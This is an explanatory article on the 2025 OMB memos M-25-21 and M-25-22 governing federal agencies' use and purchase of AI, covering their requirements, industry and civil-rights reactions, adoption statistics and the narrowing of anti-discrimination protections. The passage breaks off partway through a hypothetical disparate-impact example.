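# Reception and criticism of the 2025 White House budget office memos on federal AI (M-25-21 and M-25-22)

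## What the two memos require and what they replaced

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the government, issued two memos on artificial intelligence (AI) to the heads of federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) sets rules for how agencies use AI and manage its risks. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. The two replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 and M-24-18. The new memos apply to software that can help decide who receives a disability payment or whom federal investigators treat as a suspect. Industry groups, law firms, civil-society organisations, academics and members of Congress have since disagreed about how significant the change is.

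Russell Vought, OMB's director, signed both memos, which are dated April 3, 2025. Agencies received them that day, and the White House announced them publicly on April 7. *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, gives the same dates. Some commentaries use other dates, but the deadlines run from April 3.

### Legal basis

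OMB's management arm regularly issues memos on how agencies should buy and run technology. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the AI memos as binding guidance of this kind. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, and Andrew Selbst is a law professor. M-25-21 covers the whole executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies.

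OMB states in a footnote that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore has no duties under the memo. A company that sells AI to an agency takes on duties through its contract. A person whose claim was mishandled by an agency's software gains no new rights from the memo but keeps any rights they have under other laws.

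Congress requires guidance like this whoever is president. The two statutes appear in the notes to *Responsibility of Director*, the U.S. Code section on the OMB director's duties. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to send agencies a memo on buying and using AI and to update it every two years for ten years. The memo must recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil rights and civil liberties, and must identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact or bias. Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 added a duty to align AI contracts with that guidance and a duty on agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses, each for five years.

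President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further and told OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB responded on March 28, 2024, with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. That September, OMB (2024) applied the same approach to purchasing in M-24-18.

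President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, on January 23, signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5(b) gave OMB's director 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The deadline was March 24, and the new memos followed ten days later. OMB rescinded the old memos instead of amending them.

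### Which systems count as high-impact

The heaviest duties in M-25-21 attach to one category, high-impact AI. M-24-10 had two, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with some extra practices for the rights-impacting kind alone, not all of which survived. Under the new definition, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or ..." with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

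- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

In a footnote to M-25-22, OMB attributes this definition to M-25-21 but words the test as "the primary basis", which read literally is narrower.

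The underlying definition of AI is broad. It covers machine learning and generative AI but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. OMB adds that no system is too simple to count as AI. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which sorts patients by risk using a set of logistic regressions, an old and fairly simple statistical method.

OMB also presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the agency's actions. Several involve physical danger: safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; the movement of robots and vehicles; attack or active defence that could injure people; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; and designing or testing equipment and public works whose failure would endanger people. The health entry covers diagnosis, treatment, the medical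 functions of devices, and allocating care and controlling costs in insurance.

The law-enforcement entry is the longest. It includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, facial recognition, social media monitoring, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Separate entries cover risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or asylum, and biometric systems that identify one person among many in public places. The rest of the list covers access to government buildings, sanctions and export controls, the blocking of protected speech, federal hiring and discipline, translation that has legal force or directly informs a decision, and government benefits.

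An agency can rebut the presumption. The responsible official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time.

### One system, from classification to deployment

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants software to read each claim and its medical records and score how likely the claimant is to qualify. Staff will make the final decision but will normally follow the score. The benefits entry on OMB's list covers both applications and continued eligibility, so the software is presumed high-impact. Having staff make the final decision does not change this, because OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight. If the software only sorted incoming files by form type, an official could reasonably write that its output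 was not a principal basis for any decision.

The agency must now apply seven minimum risk management practices, two of them before launch. It must first run pre-deployment tests that reflect the outcomes it expects in real use, and prepare a plan to mitigate the risks. If the vendor will not share its code or model, the agency must test the system from outside, for example by submitting sample claims and studying the scores.

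The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. If the data include information about classes protected by anti-discrimination law, the assessment must describe that information. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool adds comments, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

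The other practices apply while the tool is in use. The agency must monitor it for declining performance and adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law, with periodic human review "where feasible". It must train claims staff to interpret the score, and repeat the training. It must also provide human oversight suited to the stakes and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm. Claimants must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and the agency may extend its existing appeals process to cover this. The agency must also give staff and the public a way to comment on the tool, where appropriate, and use their comments. The requirements for testing and an impact assessment have no such qualifiers.

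Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The rule applies only to the AI function, not to the computer system around it, so the benefits agency would switch off the scoring and keep its claims database.

M-25-21 allows two exceptions to the practices. One is a waiver, which lets the chief AI officer set aside one or more of them for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to that system, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary and justification of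 its waivers, as far as law and government policy allow, or state that it has no active ones.

The other exemption is for pilots of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to choose, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. The benefits agency could try its tool in one field office for a few months under this exemption.

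### Officials, inventories and deadlines

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who may already hold another post, such as chief information officer, but needs significant expertise in AI. The officer promotes AI adoption, advises the agency head, maintains the inventory and oversees compliance with the risk rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recasts these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", as part of its wider case that the old rules had imposed needless bureaucracy. Large departments must also convene an AI governance board, chaired at deputy secretary level and including privacy and civil rights officials. Trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" are responsible for accepting the risk of an individual system.

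The AI use case inventory is the main public record of agencies' AI uses. At least once a year, each covered agency must list its AI uses, send the list to OMB and post a public version.

The table converts the memos' day counts into calendar dates. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also gives September 30 as the date for agency strategies and contract rules.

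| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Each agency names or retains a chief AI officer |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | Large departments convene governance boards; OMB convenes a council of chief AI officers |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Large departments publish AI strategies; all agencies publish compliance plans, then repeat every two years until 2036; M-25-22 begins to apply to contracts |
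| October 20, 2025 (200 days) | Agencies settle a standard process for data ownership and intellectual property in AI contracts |
| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Agencies update internal technology and purchasing policies and adopt a generative AI policy |
| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Agencies document the minimum practices and publish waivers and findings that listed uses are not high-impact |

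### Buying AI under M-25-22

M-25-22 applies to contracts that result from solicitations (an agency's formal invitations to bid) issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency uses an option to renew or extend after that date. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part. OMB tells agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, unless people buy it mainly for its AI. The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, though agencies must consider whether to require contractors to disclose that use.

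If the benefits agency buys its scoring tool, a team that may include lawyers, privacy staff and security specialists identifies the foreseeable uses before bids arrive and makes an initial judgement on whether any of them is high-impact. When practicable, the agency must disclose that judgement in the solicitation. It must also tell bidders what documentation they will have to supply, since it cannot complete an impact assessment without information from the vendor. Before awarding the contract, it tests the proposed systems as far as practicable.

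The contract must state who owns what. The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. Without the agency's explicit consent, the vendor may never use non-public agency data, or the outputs the system produces from them, to train AI it offers publicly or commercially. For the scoring tool, this restriction protects claimants' medical records and scores.

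Other terms guard against dependence on one vendor, known as lock-in. They can include knowledge transfer to the agency, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent licensing and prices. The agency must also be able to test the system regularly during the contract, using data the vendor should not be able to see.

M-25-22 also requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. Through these contracts, private suppliers share duties that M-25-21 formally imposes only on agencies.

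In both memos, OMB also states that it is US policy to "buy American" and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with applicable law. OMB sets no quota and does not define how much of a system must be American.

### National security exclusions

Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, a statutory category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The intelligence agencies are exempt from M-25-22 and from the minimum practices in M-25-21, although OMB encourages them to follow those practices. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual AI uses, but it must apply the minimum practices to its high-impact AI outside national security systems. For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy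 in weapons.

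## The favourable view: continuity, simpler rules and faster purchasing

The administration presented the memos as a break with the past. In the White House announcement, Lynne Parker, principal deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the memos would remove unnecessary restrictions, make agencies more efficient and support a competitive American AI market. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes.

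The White House fact sheet states that the memos replace two categories of risky AI with one. Agencies account for AI through the process they already use for other technology, without new layers of approval, and file fewer reports on what they buy. The reasoning is that caution can do harm. One of the White House's examples is software at the Department of Veterans Affairs that helps clinicians find nodules in lung cancer screening, where slow adoption could mean missed diagnoses. But the lighter treatment applies mainly to lower-risk AI. OMB presumes that diagnostic AI is high-impact, so the department must still test and assess such a tool before using it.

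Outside government, supporters were more likely to praise OMB for how much it had kept.

### What the technology industry wanted

Gordon Bitko, policy chief of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, mildly welcomed the memos. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented*, he called the administration's approach "pro-innovation" and asked officials to keep drawing on companies' expertise in adopting commercial AI.

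Trade groups had generally backed the Biden memo too, according to Federal News Network, which interviewed Bitko in 2024. He complained then that OMB had drawn up a "laundry list" of high-risk uses. He wanted agencies to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By that standard, the new memos are a disappointment. OMB kept a list, though a shorter one, and neither memo mentions NIST, as lawyers at Covington & Burling pointed out (Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*).

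The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, was more specific. It sent OMB a list of requests on March 12, three weeks before the memos came out (BSA, 2025). The table compares some of those requests with the memos.

| BSA's request | What OMB did |
|---|---|
| Limit risk practices to the uses with the most significant effects | Replaced two categories with one, which covers largely the same systems |
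| Streamline impact assessments | Kept them, with less detailed instructions |
| Base risk management on one consensus framework | Dropped NIST's framework and encouraged agencies to develop their own practices |
| Give priority to commercial products | Exempted common commercial products, an exclusion already in the 2022 statute |
| Narrow the duty to report incidents | Left the specific reporting requirements out of M-25-22 |
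| Stop requiring vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version | Encouraged agencies to require this |
| Promote open standards for labelling AI-generated content | Included no such terms in M-25-22 |

BSA therefore got shorter rules but not the common framework it wanted. A company that sells to many agencies gains more from a single set of rules than from slightly shorter ones. That October, ITI was still complaining that inconsistent federal guidance slowed AI (Smith, 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*). BSA's letter presented "robust governance measures" as a way to speed up adoption and did not ask OMB to abandon safeguards (Weber, 2025, *BSA Outlines Proposals for OMB on Federal AI Placement*).

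### The argument from continuity

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that the single category leaves officials with only one determination to make, which should be "significantly easier". He said agencies could refine their existing work instead of starting again, but questioned how faithfully they would apply the rules.

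Dennis Hirsch, who directs a data governance programme at Ohio State University's law school, told IAPP that the memos left out important things but overlapped with the previous memos more than he had expected. He thought they might discourage private companies from abandoning AI governance.

Manoj Saxena, founder of the Responsible AI Institute, an advocacy organisation, welcomed the survival of the chief AI officers, their council and formal management of high-impact AI. But he told Washington Technology that OMB had missed an opportunity by omitting synthetic media that copy a person's likeness without consent from its examples of high-impact AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) confirms that the old list included them. An agency could still classify such a use as high-impact under the general definition, but OMB no longer presumes that it is.

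The Brookings article makes the fullest case for continuity. It traces the policy to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order set principles for trustworthy government AI and required agencies to list their uses, and neither Biden nor Trump has revoked it. By July 2024, at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers. Because OMB kept these structures, the money and effort that agencies had put into hiring experts, setting up reviews and cataloguing systems were not wasted. Contractors benefit from the same stability. Brookings adds that vendors rarely maintain separate standards for public and private customers, so federal rules can indirectly improve products sold elsewhere.

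Friedler and Selbst explain this continuity by pointing to the gap between principles and practice. Friedler worked on M-24-10, which gives her inside knowledge and an interest in its legacy. An executive order can tell agencies to use AI that is "accurate, reliable, and effective", but an official who runs a benefits programme still has to work out which tests to order and who must approve the results. OMB cannot write separate instructions for each use, because agencies reported more than two thousand in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to predicting suicide risk among veterans. Its small technology office also lacks the staff and expertise to inspect them all.

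OMB therefore needs a document specific enough to check compliance against and general enough to fit very different agencies. Friedler and Selbst call this an "intermediate instrument". They argue that any administration that wants agencies to apply common principles to AI will need one, whatever its politics. M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10 (roughly 9,700 words against 14,700) but keeps the same definition of AI, the same officials and the same rule that agencies must stop using AI that doesn't comply, which is consistent with it being an edited version of the earlier memo.

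They also accept more ordinary explanations. Parker worked on AI policy in the White House under Biden and in both Trump administrations. Drafting the first memo and taking public comments on it had also been a lot of work that officials would not have wanted to repeat.

The structural argument better explains why a government-wide memo still exists than why OMB kept these particular practices. Friedler and Selbst describe a different model, used in Canada, in which officials complete a questionnaire about a proposed system and the answers produce a risk score. That score determines the safeguards and how senior an official must approve the system. OMB could have adopted something similar, so keeping the minimum practices was a choice. Friedler and Selbst also treat the cuts to the language on discrimination as a real loss, despite the continuity in structure.

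OMB also kept a weakness of the old system, its reliance on agencies to police themselves. Friedler and Selbst found that, in the 2024 inventories, Veterans Affairs had obtained extensions for almost all its rights- or safety-impacting AI uses but had assessed the rest thoughtfully. The Justice Department took no extensions and entered "None" as the key risk for every system in use that it had to assess, including gunshot detection software with known accuracy problems.

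### What law firms told contractors

Law firms mostly described the new duties without judging the memos' merits. DLA Piper, for example, called the guidance risk-based and similar to a bill from the previous Congress. Such notes suggest what contractors expected to have to do, but they are weak evidence that contractors or their lawyers approved.

The firm Wiley advised in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) that AI contractors would need a way to isolate government data from their other training data, and would probably have to prove that they had done so. The ban on training commercial models with non-public data therefore creates technical work for both contractors and agencies.

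M-25-21 creates a different commercial risk by requiring agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including models, across the government, with limited exceptions. In *All American AI* (National Law Review, 2025), Sheppard Mullin warned contractors to consider the effect on their proprietary information. A company that builds a claims-scoring model for one agency might lose a sale to a second agency that reuses the code.

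The firms also pointed out the preference for American AI. Lee and colleagues judged it stronger than in the Biden memos, but noted that both parties have supported buying American. OMB does not define American AI, so a vendor that combines a US model with foreign components cannot tell from the memos how much the preference will help it.

Bonner and Ali, of the firm HWG, advised vendors to check which of their current contracts the September 30 renewal rule would affect. They also suggested getting to know officials below the chief AI officer, since those officials may now accept risks, and giving agencies the facts they need to decide whether a use is high-impact. Because OMB's list has fewer examples, they expected more ambiguity and possibly different answers from different agencies. The simplification that Anex-Ries praised therefore leaves officials with one decision to make but less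 guidance in making it.

Some provisions of M-25-22 could speed up purchasing. OMB encourages agencies to tell bidders what result they want, rather than how to achieve it, and to measure performance against that result. It also told the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to build an internal library of standard clauses and negotiated prices within 200 days. OMB required a plan within 100 days for releasing public buying guides, though Sheppard Mullin told clients to expect the guides themselves by then.

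The reviews and tests that agencies must carry out before an award take time, though, and OMB set no target for how long a purchase should take.

### Goodman's objection and the follow-up memo

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (2025) that M-25-22 largely abandons a valuable aim, using federal purchasing to influence what AI companies sell, in favour of cost, speed and good terms on data and intellectual property. She describes the Biden approach as "procurement as policy". The federal government buys so much that its demands can change what companies sell to everyone. If it insists on risk assessments, transparency and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, vendors have a reason to make these standard. Demand for testing would also encourage better methods of measuring AI, which every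 buyer needs.

She points to two losses. Unlike M-24-18, M-25-22 does not direct agencies to NIST's framework. It also drops the older memo's terms for generative AI, which required vendors to mark potentially deceptive synthetic content, disclose information about training data and evaluations, and try to filter out child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. M-25-22 contains little on generative AI beyond OMB's promise of future "playbooks". M-25-21 does require each agency to adopt a generative AI policy, but an internal policy binds a vendor only if the agency writes it into a contract.

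Goodman overstates the change when she writes that the testing requirements for rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems are gone. OMB still requires testing for high-impact AI through the clause in M-25-22 that ties contracts to M-25-21's minimum practices. She acknowledges that vendors of high-impact AI will face extra transparency and impact assessment requirements, but gives this little weight.

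Goodman's argument about the market is stronger. The clause covers only high-impact uses, and without a shared framework each agency can ask vendors for something different. A company facing dozens of different requests has less reason to build one higher standard into its product. She does credit OMB with strengthening the protections against dependence on one vendor, which could give smaller companies a chance at large contracts. But the preference for open-source licences that she welcomes appears in a footnote, among optional criteria.

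Much of the disagreement between Goodman and those who see continuity comes from reading different documents. Goodman concentrates on M-25-22, while Friedler and Selbst concentrate on M-25-21 and mention the purchasing memos only to note that they refer back to the memos on use. The safeguards for high-impact AI largely survived in M-25-21, whereas the NIST and generative AI provisions whose absence Goodman regrets had been part of purchasing policy. This does not fully explain the disagreement, since Brookings, as well as Bonner and Ali, compared both pairs of memos and still found much of the purchasing approach unchanged.

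Brookings cautions that to bind a vendor, an agency normally has to rely on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, or on its own rules and contract clauses. If a safeguard is left out of the contract, the agency has little basis for enforcing it.

OMB has since returned to using purchases to influence AI products, but for a different purpose. M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports this aim in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) but objects that vendors may evaluate their own models. Vendors can satisfy the memo with general summaries and their own benchmark scores. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading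 developers already have contracts.

Hickok contrasts this with M-25-22, which she says requires independent evaluation. M-25-22 does make independent testing the norm, but it lets agencies leave testing to the vendor "when most appropriate", provided they monitor it closely and demand detailed results. Since M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, new contracts for language models should carry those testing terms as well.

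### Whether adoption sped up

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). At first sight, this increase supports the administration's claim that lighter rules would speed up adoption.

The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Hickok gives 2,133 uses for 2024, which is consistent with growth of 69%. Counts based on OMB's first release, in December 2024, are closer to 1,700 because they predate agency submissions that raised the total. Measured from the lower figure, federal AI use more than doubled.

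Changes in reporting account for part of the rise. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The agency had begun to include research and development projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 1,070 uses, or 51%. The Energy Department's total more than quadrupled to 340, though it had also risen and fallen in earlier years.

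OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) could have raised the total by telling agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure, or lowered it by letting them report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings and generating code. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. His remark is arguably better evidence of adoption than the total, because an inventory counts kinds of use, not users. The total also includes projects that are not in regular use, since nearly 60% of entries with a known status were pilots or still in preparation.

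Even if most of the growth is real, it is hard to credit the memos with it. Reported uses had tripled the year before, from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024, while the supposedly burdensome Biden rules were taking effect. Reporting changes inflated that rise too, but nothing in the record suggests that the old rules had stopped adoption. M-25-22 also had little time to affect the inventories, which were due on December 22, less than three months after it began to apply to contracts and following a 43-day government shutdown. Few systems bought under the new rules could have gone through a competition and into the inventory by then.

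Cheap government-wide deals are another possible cause. xAI agreed to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged a dollar. Offers like these could spread chatbots quickly under almost any version of OMB's rules.

Brookings also examined what slows agencies down, using job postings, inventories and interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. It found a shortage of skilled staff, a culture that avoids risk, difficulties with purchasing and funding, and low public trust. Barbaccia's diagnosis is therefore partly right, but many of the obstacles lie outside the memos. Agencies begin preparing budgets a year and a half before the money is available. Getting approval to collect public feedback under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months. The required security authorisations suit software that rarely changes, and M-25-22 keeps that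 requirement.

Staffing got worse after the change of administration. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but Brookings counted only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. Federal job cuts may also have removed recently hired specialists, who were easier to dismiss.

The interviews suggest that the memos could help by giving technologists cover to experiment. Those who had turned pilots into working systems said that a supportive supervisor mattered, and that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them this cover. A memo that directs agencies to adopt AI can provide it even if it changes few of the underlying rules.

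## The civil-rights objection: which protections were removed

On March 6, 2025, four weeks before OMB issued the memos, thirteen organisations wrote to Vought asking him to keep M-24-10's main safeguards. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Urban League and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups. In the letter, which the ACLU (2025) published, they defended M-24-10's minimum practices and its transparency rules, including the public inventories. The table compares their requests with the text OMB issued.

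| What the groups asked OMB to keep | What M-25-21 does |
|---|---|
| Annual public inventories of AI uses | Keeps them |
| Plain-language inventory entries, and notice to people who use a service that relies on AI | Drops both requirements |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Drops it |
| Impact assessments | Keeps them, but not the advice against using AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks |
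| Realistic testing and independent review | Keeps both, in less detail |
| Ongoing monitoring | Keeps it, but requires testing and human review only "where feasible" and sets no annual minimum |
| Human review of contested decisions | Keeps it, "when appropriate" |
| Feedback from the public and affected people | Keeps a way to comment, but not the duty to consult affected communities |
| A way to opt out of AI | Drops it, except in pilots |

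The groups chose arguments that might appeal to the administration. They wrote that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money and that Trump's own 2020 order had directed agencies to look for uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks. They also argued that federal law required the safeguards. This is true of the inventories but less clear for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act directs OMB to identify best practices for reducing "discriminatory impact or bias", but it does not require agencies to follow any particular one, so OMB had legal room to make cuts. Even so, the statute refers to discriminatory impact, while OMB's description of the new memo's scope refers only to "unlawful discrimination".

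### How the groups responded

The ACLU welcomed the final memo's retention of testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight, appeals and the duty to discontinue AI that is not safe or fair enough. It objected that OMB had removed express notice of adverse decisions, which left the people affected with less information. Its short statement named no other lost protection, so it understates what OMB cut, which also included opt-outs and the duty to test for differences between demographic groups.

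The Leadership Conference was harsher. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Mariah Wildgen accepted that the memo was strong in some areas but argued that, without explicit language on civil-rights enforcement and transparency, it "opens the door for faulty and harmful AI".

Much of Wildgen's case was about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group first led by Elon Musk. She cited reports that DOGE was using AI to decide which staff and resources to cut, and allegations that it was using AI to look for workers who opposed the president. If true, these reports make weak safeguards more worrying, but they are not evidence of what OMB changed. She also overstates her case when she says the memo lacks explicit civil-rights guidance, because impact assessments must still cover civil rights.

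The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, also signed the letter. EPIC (2025) announced this the day the groups sent it and noted that it had previously asked OMB for stronger requirements on agencies' AI. The announcement predates the new memos, so it is evidence of what EPIC wanted OMB to keep, not of what it thought of the memos.

### Notice and opt-outs

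Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refused benefit or a transaction flagged as fraudulent. The notice had to include a clear way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice when immediate notice would be inappropriate, for example during an active criminal investigation.

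M-25-21 has no equivalent notice requirement. Other laws may still require an agency to tell someone that it has refused a claim, but the memo does not require the agency to say that it used AI. This omission also weakens the right of appeal that OMB kept, because claimants who don't know that a model scored their file won't know to challenge the score.

M-24-10 also required agencies to give people a prominent and convenient way to choose a human alternative to AI, where practicable. The requirement did not cover AI used solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it if offering a human alternative would cause the agency undue hardship or produce less fair results. OMB's example of unfairness was a disparate impact on a protected group, meaning unequal effects regardless of intent.

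M-25-21 requires opt-outs only in pilots, and then only "when possible". Claimants might therefore be able to opt out of an AI tool during a three-month trial but lose that option when the agency adopts the tool permanently.

### Testing for unequal results

OMB cut most heavily in the rules on unequal results. Before using rights-impacting AI, agencies had to take four steps under M-24-10:

1. Document any data about protected classes, such as race or age, and assess whether the model could use other information as a proxy for them, as a postcode can stand in for race.
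2. Test whether the model's accuracy or reliability differed significantly between demographic groups in real-world conditions.
3. Mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity.
4. Stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination.

OMB still requires agencies to describe data about protected classes. Agencies must also record possible effects on civil rights and any plans to mitigate harms "such as unlawful discrimination". They no longer have to look for proxies for these classes or compare results between groups.

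The rule on monitoring changed similarly. M-24-10 told agencies to watch specifically for discrimination, including discrimination caused by unforeseen circumstances or by changes to the system, its context or its data. OMB moved this list of causes into the general monitoring rule and left out the word "discrimination". Agencies must now look for adverse effects on the AI's performance and security, including any that may violate civil-rights law.

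The words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in M-25-21. In the old memo, OMB told chief AI officers to promote equity in how their agencies governed AI, required equity officials on governance boards, and asked agencies to report risks of inequitable outcomes in their inventories. Goodman found that OMB had also removed "equity" and "bias" from the purchasing memo, which mentions civil-rights compliance but contains little else on the subject.

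### Uses no longer presumed high-impact

OMB also shortened the list of uses that it presumes to be high-impact. Besides the copying of a person's likeness, Brookings noted the loss of election infrastructure. OMB also dropped:

- detecting emotions or deception
- monitoring students, predicting their progress and influencing admissions
- screening private tenants and valuing homes
- choosing whom to audit financially
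- recommendations on adoption, child custody and child protection

The civil-society groups' letter gave eight examples of uses that the old rules covered. OMB kept the presumption for two of them: limits on protected speech, and law enforcement's use of risk assessments and facial recognition. It narrowed two more, so that the presumption covers employment only in federal jobs, and housing and lending only in federal programmes. It dropped the remaining four: emotion detection, copied likenesses, child welfare and surveillance of schoolchildren.

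An agency can still classify any of these uses as high-impact under the general definition, which mentions education and housing. Decisions on student aid probably remain on the list, because it covers federal benefits and loans. Few federal agencies run schools or decide custody cases, which limits the practical effect of some deletions.

The main loss is transparency. Agencies must publish a summary of their reasons for exempting a listed use, but they don't have to explain publicly why they decided that the safeguards do not apply to an unlisted use.

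### Editing or a change of policy

Friedler and Selbst consider whether OMB made these cuts to change policy or to shorten the memo. Some look like editing. M-24-10 contained two instructions to monitor AI, a general one and another about discrimination in the section on rights-impacting AI. It also repeated the order to stop using AI that did not comply. Once OMB had merged the categories, the repetition could have seemed unnecessary. Friedler and Selbst are also unsure how to interpret the shorter instructions for impact assessments, since the first memo may have had to explain things that agencies now know.

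They conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, because it removed "equity" and "bias" entirely and narrowed its focus to discrimination that is already illegal. M-24-10 had also covered harm that no law prohibited. They argue that the vague new instruction to use "appropriate mitigations" lets officials claim to have complied while doing little. They attribute the loss of notice and opt-outs instead to a wider move from protecting individuals' rights to managing overall risk, which they also see in the European Union's AI Act.

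Small edits elsewhere support their reading. In M-24-10, OMB's list of risks included AI outputs that are discriminatory "or have a discriminatory effect". M-25-21 instead lists outputs that discriminate "on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new entry is one word longer, so OMB was not trying to save space. OMB also deleted the word "equitable" from its description of good public consultation.

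OMB dropped M-24-10's definitions of equity and algorithmic discrimination but copied its definition of an AI model into the new memo. All three came from Biden orders that Trump later revoked, so the revocations alone may not explain why OMB dropped the first two.

### Why the limit to unlawful discrimination matters

The narrower focus became more important on April 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order rejects disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination and calls the doctrine unconstitutional. Friedler and Selbst reply that the order's position is not current law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court, but agencies answer to the president, and their lawyers may follow the order when deciding what is unlawful.

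Friedler and Selbst consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A model can learn patterns from its data that disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people who qualify for a disability benefit apply for it, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The agency's scoring tool wrongly gives a low score to 5% of group A (400 people) and 15% of group B (300 people). The tool has no data on group membership, but it treats gaps in medical records as a sign of good health, and people in group B have more gaps because they live further from clinics.

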